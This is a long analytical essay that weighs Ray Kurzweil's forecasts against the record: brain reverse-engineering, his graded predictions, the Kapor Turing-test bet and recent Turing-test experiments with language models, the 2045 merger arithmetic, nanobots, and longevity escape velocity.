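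The first step was better brain scanning. In 2005, scans showed roughly where activity occurred but very little about what the brain was computing. Kurzweil compared this to holding magnetic sensors near a computer and noticing that one circuit board becomes busy whenever a database changes. He expected scans to improve exponentially and microscopic robots to eventually scan the brain from inside. Researchers would use the data to model each region, check the model against the region itself, and leave out details that made no difference. Engineers could then improve the methods the researchers found and run them on electronics about a million times faster than neurons.

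Kurzweil had a working example from Lloyd Watts, who was also the source of his estimate for hearing. Watts had modelled a large part of the human auditory system from data on its neurons and their connections, and the resulting software could locate and identify sounds in real time.

Kurzweil also argued that the task was manageable because a brain region can be simpler to describe than the neurons it contains. He compared this to electronics, where a single transistor takes complicated equations to describe, but a circuit of several hundred transistors that multiplies two numbers takes only a few formulas.

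In 2005 Kurzweil counted several hundred specialized regions in the brain. His 2012 book *How to Create a Mind* simplified the task considerably by proposing that the whole neocortex, the folded outer layer where most human thinking takes place, runs a single algorithm. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he said the neocortex consists of about 300 million copies of a module of roughly 100 neurons, and acknowledged that this went against the spirit of a lot of neuroscience.

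In this theory, each module recognizes one pattern. Some modules respond to simple shapes, such as the crossbar of a capital A, and others much higher in the hierarchy respond to irony or beauty. The modules exchange probabilities, and the brain builds the hierarchy as it learns.

Kurzweil supports the idea of a single algorithm by pointing out that in people blind from birth, an area that normally processes edges and shading handles language instead. This is good evidence that parts of the neocortex are flexible, but it doesn't show what the common algorithm is, or whether it is simple enough to copy. Kurzweil thought the algorithm's mathematics closely resembled that of hierarchical hidden Markov models. A program using a hidden Markov model works out the most probable sequence of things it cannot observe, such as the words a speaker intended, from a noisy signal. The hierarchical version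 nests these models, so that sounds form words and words form phrases. Kurzweil had helped to pioneer the technique about twenty years earlier, which may have inclined him to see the resemblance.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged this plan in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to speed up enormously, and they saw no sign of that.

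They thought progress was more likely to slow down because of what they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their view that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

The objection is strong because it holds even if Kurzweil is right that tools improve exponentially. Suppose scanners double in power every two years, but each new step in understanding requires twice as much data as the last. Researchers will then take one step every two years, so their understanding will grow linearly while their tools improve exponentially. To predict when the software would arrive, Kurzweil needed to know how many steps remained and how quickly they were getting harder, and he had no measure of either.

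In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), published about a week later, Kurzweil complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. He does address the brain's complexity in the book. He argues that much of the detail is random, and that researchers needn't model every dimple on a neuron, just as they needn't model every flaw on the surface of a transistor. The two sides disagreed about whether the variation matters to how the brain thinks, and nobody knew enough in 2011 to settle this. Each discovery adds to the work if the variation matters, but researchers can ignore it if it is mostly noise.

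Kurzweil also argued that software improves exponentially. His best example, taken from a 2010 report to the US president, is a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. But mathematicians already knew exactly what a solution to this problem looked like and had a slow method for finding it, while nobody had even a slow program for general intelligence to speed up.

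Allen had also called systems such as IBM's Watson brittle and unable to generalize. Watson had beaten the two best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Kurzweil replied that people are often brittle outside their specialities too, and that Watson had picked up its knowledge by reading 200 million pages. The first part of this reply seems weak, since a human quiz champion can also do unrelated tasks, such as cooking dinner. The second part turned out to be important, because later systems also learned from enormous amounts of text.

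Lincoln Cannon, a writer sympathetic to the singularity, raised a different objection to Allen's argument in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011). He argued that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. This removes the complexity brake if the scan captures everything that matters. It also means returning to the version of the plan that needs more computing power, because someone who doesn't know which details matter has to copy them all.

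### The size of the genome

A year earlier, Kurzweil had argued with the biologist PZ Myers about how complicated the brain's design is. Kurzweil bases his estimate on the human genome, which has three billion base pairs, or six billion bits (about 800 million bytes). Much of it is repetitive, so he compresses it to about 50 million bytes. He assigns half of that to the brain, and those 25 million bytes would correspond to about a million lines of code.

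In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (August 2010), Myers called the premise "utterly false". He wrote that the genome contains molecular tools rather than a design for the brain, and that the brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. For example, Kurzweil's method shrinks the gene for RHEB, a small protein active in the brain, to about 12 bytes. But RHEB's effects depend on several other proteins, and biologists had to discover those effects by experiment because nobody could have calculated them from the gene.

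Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed deriving the brain from the genome. He had cited the genome as one of several reasons to reject the claim that simulating a brain would take trillions of lines of code. Another was repetition in the brain, such as a module of four types of neuron that occurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum. SkepticBlog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) noted that both men now agreed that the genome is no use for reverse engineering, so their disagreement was about whether the genome's size limits the brain's complexity.

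Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, said it does not. The number of transistors in a processor doesn't limit the size of the programs people will write for it, and a perfect imitation of the processor doesn't come with those programs.

Both have a point. If the same genome and the same conditions reliably produce a working infant brain, then the genome plus a description of those conditions is a complete recipe. Kurzweil's argument works only if the description of the conditions is short. He did consider the cell's machinery, and said that including it wouldn't change the order of magnitude, but Myers's examples suggest that most of the difficulty lies there. A short recipe can also be very hard to find. A few lines of code can draw an endlessly detailed picture, and someone who has only the picture may never recover the code.

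The comparison with a processor damages Kurzweil's argument less than Myers thought. Kurzweil had written in 2005 that experience increases the information in a brain to about a billion times the amount in the genome. He could therefore accept that the programs come later and claim only that the system that learns them is compact.

Myers's better objection was that Kurzweil had "provided no baseline value for his exponential growth claim" and couldn't say how much scientists knew about the brain, how much they needed to know, or how fast they were learning it. The same objection applies to Kurzweil's reply to Allen. Without a baseline, the ten years he allowed for software were a guess.

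### How the software arrived

Large language models, the systems behind the recent advances in AI, are neural networks trained on text, not copies of scanned brains. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, a program repeatedly has the network predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, and adjusts the connections to reduce it. With enough text and computing power, the network learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, although nobody wrote rules for any of these.

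Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described simplified artificial neurons in 1943, and by the 1960s Frank Rosenblatt had built a one-layer network that could recognize printed letters. One layer isn't enough for some simple tasks, such as firing when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit fires when its weighted inputs add up to more than a threshold θ. It must not fire when neither input is on, so θ is at least zero. Each weight must exceed θ, since either input alone should make the unit fire. But then the two weights together also exceed θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof of related limits in 1969, and most of the funding for such networks disappeared.

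Adding layers solves the problem, as Rosenblatt told Kurzweil in 1964, but large networks with many layers need far more computing and data than anyone had then. Kurzweil calculates that computing became about 2.8 billion times cheaper between 1969 and 2016. He attributes the success of neural networks to this fall in price and to the growth in training data. This explanation suits his theory, but the timing supports it, since people had the basic idea for half a century before computing was cheap enough to use it on a large scale.

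So Kurzweil was right that computing power would matter a great deal, and Allen and Greaves were wrong about creating something from scratch. They may still be right that the brain gets harder to understand the more scientists study it. But engineers could make progress on AI without waiting for neuroscience, and even without understanding in detail how their own networks solve problems. Kurzweil now says this is one of the main advantages of the approach.

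Kurzweil also deserves some credit for his diagnosis around 2012. Asked why AI did not yet match people, he said that programs ran on hardware that was too weak, couldn't build their own hierarchies of patterns, and needed a much better education. Networks with many layers, trained on huge collections of text, improved on all three.

His proposed route did much worse. The basic unit of the successful networks comes from a rough 1943 model of the neuron, and the networks owe almost nothing to the detailed scans he was counting on. They are not hierarchical hidden Markov models either. Engineers train them by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that real brains probably can't learn this way, because they seem to lack the necessary backward connections. In the same book he expected technology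 to move towards imitating nature, though he noted that aircraft designers had not copied the anatomy of birds. The designers of language models did not closely copy the brain either.

In 2024 Kurzweil described deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as "re-creating the powers of the neocortex". This is a looser claim than his 2005 prediction that engineers would copy the brain's methods, and it removes his original justification for allowing ten years for software. Human-level AI could still arrive in 2029, but its software would then come from a different source than the one he used to calculate the date.

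## Kurzweil's predictions against the record, and the date of 2029

The ten years Kurzweil allowed for software were a guess, so anyone who trusts his date of 2029 is relying largely on his record with other dates. Kurzweil graded his own predictions from one book as 86% correct, but independent graders of the same book arrived at about half that figure. His admirers often cite the 86%. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who founded Singularity University with him, calls it extraordinary in *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* (Diamandis, 2026) and thinks human-level AI is on track for 2029.

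### Where the 86% comes from

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His figure of 86% correct combines the first two groups. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within a year or two. He thought it fair to count these because the book made its forecasts by decade.

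IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that in an earlier grading of the book, Kurzweil counted only 108 predictions and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, for a combined 94%. The number of predictions depends on how the grader divides the text, because a paragraph about portable computers can be counted as one prediction or five.

The claim also became broader as people repeated it. Luu, a programmer who has compared the records of several futurists, quotes Diamandis describing the 147 as the predictions Kurzweil "has made since the 1990's", though they cover one target year in one book. In his 2026 newsletter, Diamandis lists the collapse of the Soviet Union, a computer's defeat of the world chess champion and the growth of the Internet as the first successes. Kurzweil takes credit for predicting all three, but those predictions come from an earlier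 book, so they aren't part of the 86%.

### What other people found

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, was dissatisfied with the ratings he found online. He picked ten of the predictions for 2009 at random and judged five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. He then asked for volunteers on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on a Reddit page about the future. He published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013).

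He split the predictions into 172 statements. Eighteen people offered to assess them and nine did, making 531 judgments on a five-point scale from true to false. Each worked through the statements in a random order, so nobody could choose the easy ones. A separate group on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for useful work, made another 204 judgments.

Armstrong explained his instructions to the graders in a companion post, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*. Some instructions favoured Kurzweil, giving every prediction two extra years, until 2011, and telling graders not to mark predictions down for being obvious. Others were strict, requiring graders to interpret words like "routinely" as a reader would have in 1999 and not to give vague statements the benefit of the doubt. Armstrong's test was whether a person who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

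In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, and 34 people made 3,078 judgments on 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

| Target year | Graded by | Statements | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
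|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The volunteers' percentages are shares of all the judgments they made, so people who graded more statements have more influence on them. One of the nine graded all 172 and supplied almost a third of the judgments for 2009. When Armstrong gave each person equal weight, the result hardly changed.

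The 2019 graders were unanimous on only five of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, all of which they called false. Most of these concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that the caller would seem to be in the room. *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*, a table that Armstrong posted later, gives the average score and the spread of opinion for each prediction. The prediction with the best average was that a human underclass would still exist. The second best was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

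### Why the scores differ so much

Lateness explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's score for his 2009 predictions and the score Armstrong's volunteers gave them, although it is the usual excuse made for him. Kurzweil classed only 12 of his 147 predictions as late, and he would still have scored 78% if he had counted those as wrong. The volunteers scored him at 42% even though they allowed two extra years. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about predictions that Kurzweil called entirely correct.

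Kurzweil marks as correct his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. Some of his evidence fits, such as hearing aids and health monitors woven into underwear. But he also counts phones in shirt pockets, music players clipped to blouses and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Few readers in 1999 would have taken "embedded in clothing" to mean "in a pocket". He argues that he said only that such computers would be common, and that "personal computer" should cover any computer that serves an individual. One commenter on Armstrong's post treats the prediction as wrong.

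Kurzweil also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He rates this prediction essentially correct. To get close to a dozen, he imagines someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, a music player, a headset, a notebook computer and a printer. He adds that chips with several processing cores would soon push the total past twelve. A commenter objected that a chip with several cores is still one computer, and suspected that Kurzweil calls a product "common" when he means only that it is on sale.

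That suspicion looks right in the case of three-dimensional chips, which Kurzweil said would be in common use. He defends the prediction by pointing out that most image sensors were already built in layers. But he also cites a forecast that one of the main stacking methods would have 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015, six years after the prediction was due. His defense is stronger for displays that project images directly onto the eye. He had predicted only that some would exist, and some did, so the critic who called this false was mistaken.

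Kurzweil also predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. When he wrote his review, IBM was building such a machine and expected it to start work in 2012. A critic had called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said it was off by a few years. Both descriptions fit the numbers, because the new machine was to be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest one then running. That is a huge shortfall in speed, but only a three-year delay if speeds double every year. The prediction fails under Armstrong's rules, even with the two years of grace.

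Kurzweil argues that a short delay vindicates him, because his critics say he is off by decades or centuries, or that the thing he predicts will never happen. That's a fair answer to someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible, but a weaker one to someone who wants to know when to expect it. Kurzweil says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, and he wanted his to reach the market when the world was ready for them. An inventor who built a product for 2009 and found customers only in 2012 might well have gone out of business.

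The graders' numbers have problems too. People on LessWrong pointed out that many of the predictions come true or fail together, so the 172 statements amount to far fewer than 172 independent tests. Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also raise Kurzweil's score. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One grader marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one out of two for a prediction that most people would say had failed.

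No one knows what a good score would be, either. The predictions weren't answers to yes-or-no questions, so guessing wouldn't be expected to score 50%. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) came to much the same view. That view seems about right for the predictions for 2009. It is harder to defend for 2019, where two-thirds of the judgments went against him, although Armstrong suspected that most people writing in 1999 would have done a lot worse.

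### What the record implies for 2029

Some readers of the 2019 results wondered whether Kurzweil predicts the right developments but consistently gets their timing wrong. If he is always about ten years early, human-level AI would arrive in 2039 instead of 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he thinks, it would arrive in 2059, since he was writing in 1999 and expected it in thirty years.

Neither correction has much support. Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. Other predictions came true for reasons unrelated to his trends. He expected most meetings to be remote by 2019, and this happened in 2020 because of a pandemic, with technology that had been good enough for years. Armstrong expected some predictions to be right, some too early and some simply wrong, with no constant delay.

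Kurzweil seems to have done better on software than on hardware or biology. A commenter reviewing the 2019 predictions in 2020 saw no sign of carbon nanotube chips, but noted that speech recognition, live captions and everyday machine translation had arrived within the previous few years. The commenter doubted that anyone extrapolating from the language software of 1999 would have predicted them. This is one person's impression, but it's some reason to take the 2029 forecast more seriously than the overall scores suggest.

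### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil has tied the 2029 forecast to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he predicted in his 2005 book that computers would pass it "by the end of the 2020s" and took passing as a sign of intelligence indistinguishable from a human's. Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, had already bet against him on this in 2002. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

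Alan Turing left most of the details of his test open in 1950, so the two men had to write their own rules. Kurzweil (2002) sets them out in *A wager on the Turing test*. A committee picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message, spending two hours on each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The foils try to seem human, and everyone, including the computer, may invent a life story. The judges must be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines or genetic changes.

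The computer then has to pass two tests. First, it must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Because judges could simply call every candidate human, each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. For the second test, the median of the computer's three ranks must be at least as high as the median for two of the three human foils.

Even a perfect imitation could easily fail this test through bad luck. If the judges could not tell the four candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would finish in the top two about half the time. Ties count in its favour, so its chances on the ranking would be better than even.

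How much that matters depends on how many trials the computer must pass. A session has at least three, but the rules do not specify whether it must pass one, most or all of them. If it has a 60% chance of passing each trial and the trials are independent, it has a 94% chance of passing at least one out of three, but only a 22% chance of passing all three. Kurzweil can also call for extra sessions before the final one in 2029 if he finds the money, although the foundation need not hold more than two. The committee, which includes one member for each side and one neutral member, may have to decide what counts as a pass before anyone can say who won.

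Kurzweil hasn't claimed early success on weak evidence. In 2014, contest organisers announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking, posted a transcript of his conversation with it and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

He has also said that short tests are too easy. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalled Turing suggesting that about 15 minutes would be enough, and disagreed. Turing's figure was five minutes, and *Who are you?* (2026) points out that it was part of a forecast rather than the test. Turing expected that by around 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of picking the right candidate after five minutes.

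### Machines that pass a short test

Machines have now done better than that. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego when they began the work, released their results in 2025 and published an extended version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in a journal in 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, half as the interrogator and half as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. An interrogator who guessed at random would choose the machine half the time.

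The researchers gave some of the language models the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They told others little more than to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

| Machine | Persona | Chosen as the human by undergraduates | By Prolific users | Overall |
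|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the real people. This is stronger evidence than the result for LLaMa, which was close enough to 50% among undergraduates that the researchers couldn't rule out guessing. Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none. Even without the persona, interrogators picked the right candidate only 64% of the time, so GPT-4.5 still met Turing's forecast, though about 25 years late.

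The median five-minute game had only eight messages. Interrogators facing LLaMa did better in longer games, which suggested that more time might help them identify the machines. Jones and Bergen therefore ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. They report that three systems reached at least 50% with suitable prompts. Only GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had done so in the short games, so the third must be GPT-5 in the longer ones. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model has since passed in Finland too.

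*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the result accurately enough, but the result doesn't decide Kurzweil's bet. The bet's interviews last eight times as long as the longest games in the experiment. The bet's committee also chooses the judges, who can prepare. Most of the experiment's interrogators were students or paid volunteers, and most made small talk. In the five-minute games, they asked about daily life 61% of the time and tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the machine to ignore its instructions, but few tried either. A judge with two hours could do both and then check the machine's life story for contradictions.

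In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) put that question to users of Metaculus, a forecasting site. It was still undecided at the end of October 2025, when 525 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

### How much depends on the definition

At the same date, Metaculus users' median forecast for an AI passing a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test" was May 2029, with a quarter of the probability after October 2033. That implies a 50% to 75% chance by the end of 2029, compared with 85% for the bet. The gap suggests that forecasters consider the bet's version somewhat easier, though different people may have answered the two questions. Metaculus users also gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040.

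A bigger uncertainty is whether passing any Turing test amounts to human-level intelligence. The experiment gives good reason for doubt, because the persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% by improving its acting, without adding to its knowledge. A machine that knows far more than any person even has to hide this to pass. Interrogators mostly explained their choices by the witness's style or the flow of the conversation, and one gave a witness's mistake as a reason for thinking it was human.

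The expert surveys Bostrom uses set the standard as the ability to do most human jobs. A machine could therefore win the bet for Kurzweil by conversing convincingly for two hours without meeting that standard, or meet it and lose the bet because it could not convincingly describe a childhood it never had. Kurzweil treats the two abilities as arriving together. This made sense when he expected engineers to copy the brain, since a working copy would presumably have both. Systems that learn from text may acquire them at different times.

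In a film based on Kurzweil's 2005 book, an AI character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would win the money under the rules, but says his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct". He hasn't said how much longer the delay would have to be to count against his forecast.

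## Merging with machines by 2045

Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI in the sixteen years after it reaches human level. He predicts that they will connect their brains to external computers in the 2030s, and that by 2045 those computers will have greatly multiplied their intelligence, a result he calls the singularity. He derived the 2045 date from a forecast of computing costs that his later figures contradict. The merger also depends on devices nobody has built, and philosophers dispute whether a person would survive it.

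### Where 2045 comes from

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil compared the computing power manufactured each year with the power of all human brains. AI Impacts has reconstructed the argument, which starts from an estimate that all living brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second (ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each). By the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend about $10¹² a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases. Each year's new machines would then match all human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's production would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.

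Kurzweil set the threshold at adding a billion times all human brainpower every year, because he thought that adding the equivalent of all human brainpower wouldn't expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts couldn't see why the smaller amount wouldn't be disruptive, or why a billion times that amount was the right threshold. It suggested that the billion might make sense as an upper limit, by which point something drastic should already have happened.

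The bigger problem is the speed of the second step. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings, and Kurzweil allowed about fourteen years for them, or one every five to six months. In *A singularity q + a*, a set of questions and answers about the book, Kurzweil (2005) gave a figure for 2030 a hundred times higher, but that still requires a doubling every eight months. At the sixteen-month pace of his 2024 book, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ by the mid-2030s, only a few years late, but wouldn't buy 10²⁶ until the 2070s. Spending ten times as much on computing would bring that date forward by less than five years.

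The 2045 date depended on an accelerating growth rate, which Kurzweil has since dropped. In the introduction to his 2024 book, he says the world has "kept on schedule" for the singularity, but his supporting chart shows a roughly constant doubling time, which does not lead to his threshold in 2045.

Kurzweil has also changed what he expects to happen in 2045. In his 2005 answers, he called the merger "just the precursor" to the singularity, which would come when machines redesigned themselves so quickly that people without enhancements couldn't follow. This is close to Good's intelligence explosion. In 2024 he wrote that by the singularity he means people expanding their brains with computers.

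Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each of which builds on the information processing of the one before. Physics and chemistry produced atoms and molecules, DNA let living things record their own designs, and animals evolved brains. In the fourth epoch, humans used their brains and thumbs to make technology that could also store and process information. The fifth is the merger, which he expects to begin when a machine passes the Turing test in 2029. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter arranged to do as much computing as possible. In 2005 he thought this might take only a couple of centuries if wormholes provided a way around the speed of light. The scheme is a way of arranging the past. It makes the merger look like the natural next step but gives no independent support for its date.

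### How much more intelligent people would become

Kurzweil has given at least three figures for the gain from merging with machines. In his 2024 book, he predicts that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him predicting a billionfold gain. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown* gives a thousandfold gain, dated 2035 in one place and 2045 in another, but it is a loose summary of a video interview and may have garbled what he said.

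Suppose that in 2029 a person can afford computing equal to one brain, and that the computing a dollar buys doubles every sixteen months. By 2045, after twelve doublings, the same annual spending would buy about 4,000 times as much.

| Gain | Doublings | Date reached at 16 months per doubling | Doubling time needed to reach it by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 2042 | 19 months |
| 4,000 | 12 | 2045 | 16 months |
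| 1 million | 20 | 2056 | 10 months |
| 1 billion | 30 | 2069 | 6 months |

Of the three gains, cheaper hardware would therefore deliver only the thousandfold one by 2045. That gain would not arrive in the 2030s, although Kurzweil predicts in his 2024 book that the non-biological part of the mind will have thousands of times the brain's capacity when people first connect to the cloud.

Kurzweil can reply, as he did on the Lex Fridman Podcast, that better software multiplies the gains from hardware. To turn 4,000 into a million, software would have to double in efficiency every two years, which doesn't seem far-fetched. For a billion, it would have to double about every eleven months. In the same interview he pointed out that the computing used to train the largest AI models had been doubling every six months. But he acknowledged that costs were falling more slowly than that, so companies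 were also spending more. An individual couldn't keep increasing their spending that way for sixteen years.

All of this concerns computing power. Nobody knows how to measure whether a person has become a million times more intelligent.

### Nanobots and brain implants

Kurzweil expects nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, to connect the brain to computers outside the body. Billions of them would travel through the bloodstream into the brain's capillaries, the fine vessels that pass close to almost every neuron. Each nanobot could be simple, since it would carry signals between nearby neurons and those computers.

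Kurzweil wants to connect the cloud to the top of the neocortex's hierarchy of patterns, where he places abstract ideas. The top level is fairly small, so a connection there needs to reach fewer neurons. Simulated neurons in the cloud would add levels above it, and he thinks these would allow kinds of thought that people now can't imagine. He compares describing such thoughts to explaining the value of music to someone who has never heard any.

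The non-biological part would soon do most of the thinking. Kurzweil treats the biological brain's capacity as essentially fixed, while computers keep improving. If the computers had thousands of times the brain's capacity, the brain would contribute less than a thousandth of the total. By 2045, on his figures, it would contribute less than a millionth. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) says people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up the biological core altogether. That seems a natural consequence of Kurzweil's numbers, since neurons are far slower than electronic circuits and would hold back any thought that had to pass through them.

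Existing implants do much less. According to C5N, an Argentine news channel, in 2026 researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health enabled paralysed people to control a digital avatar that speaks and gestures at the same time. Software translates their neural activity into words and movements. Current trials aim to restore communication and movement, not to make healthy people more intelligent. Researchers still have to make implants safe and stable and keep their signals usable for long enough. No existing device can circulate through the brain and enhance it.

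Kurzweil accepts some of this. He said in the podcast interview that devices like the one made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, lack the necessary bandwidth, and that he probably wouldn't be the first to have a connection put in his brain. He thinks nanobots will provide the bandwidth. In 2005 he expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, with table-top machines making almost any product from cheap raw materials. C5N reports that he now expects the nanobots in the 2040s and 2050s. If that is accurate, they would arrive too late for the high-bandwidth connection he expects in the 2030s.

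More bandwidth might not be enough. A speech implant picks up signals for a skill the patient's brain already has, and engineers can check its output against the words the patient was trying to say. A cloud extension would have to send new ideas in a form the brain could use, and nobody knows what that form would be. The merger therefore depends on Kurzweil's theory that the neocortex is millions of copies of one learning module, a theory that AI turned out not to need. If the theory is right, a brain might learn to use extra modules the way an infant's brain learns to use its own.

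Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level in 2029 and people to connect to it some years later. His reassurance that superintelligence "will be us" doesn't cover the years in between, when the most capable systems would be separate from us. When the podcast's host asked about jobs, Kurzweil said that the outcome depends on how quickly people can merge with AI, and that it might be bad if machines overcame their main problems while people remained unenhanced.

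### Living long enough

In 2005 Kurzweil described three "bridges" to an indefinitely long life, which would allow people to survive until the merger. Diet, supplements and medical care would keep them alive until biotechnology could slow ageing, and biotechnology would keep them alive until nanobots and AI could repair the body. He expected the second stage to peak in the 2010s and overcome most major diseases, which did not happen. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he claimed in 2009 that technology could restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which did not happen either.

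Kurzweil expects medicine to reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which it adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. In 2024, when he was 76, he told TIME that research was already giving back about four months for each year that passed. That year he predicted escape velocity in 2029 for people who take good care of themselves. He has since moved the date to 2032, according to Zerkalo.az, an Azerbaijani news site.

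The four months are roughly in line with past gains. Kurzweil cites a rise in life expectancy from 48 in 1900 to over 80 now, which is a little more than three months per year. But these figures are for newborns, and someone who is already old benefits only if death rates fall at old ages.

The required fall can be estimated. An adult's risk of dying within the year roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so it rises by about 9% a year. If medicine cuts the death rate at every age by a fraction r each year, a person's risk changes by a factor of

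2^(1/8) × (1 − r)

each year. The risk stays level when r is about 8%. Death rates at every adult age would therefore have to fall by 8% a year, every year, for as long as people wanted to stay at escape velocity. A drug that halved the risk of death at every age would be the greatest medical advance in history, but it would only set the clock back eight years, once. Doctors would need another one as good eight years later.

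People would still die after reaching escape velocity. If a seventy-year-old's risk of dying stayed at 2% a year, she could expect to live another fifty years on average, though half the people in her position would die within about 34 years. To reach the life expectancy of 1,400 years that Bostrom uses in his 2026 paper on timing, the risk would have to fall to about one in 1,400 a year. Kurzweil accepts that accidents and infections would continue to kill people, and he doesn't claim literal immortality for this stage.

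Research on ageing has produced nothing close to this in humans, and no method has been proven to lengthen human life substantially. In 2005, Kurzweil cited an experiment in which mice lived 20% longer after scientists blocked a gene in their fat cells, but that was a one-time gain in another species. Researchers are also testing drugs that remove senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but stay in the body and can cause inflammation and damage tissue. Trials in people are at an early stage and haven't shown that these drugs substantially lengthen life.

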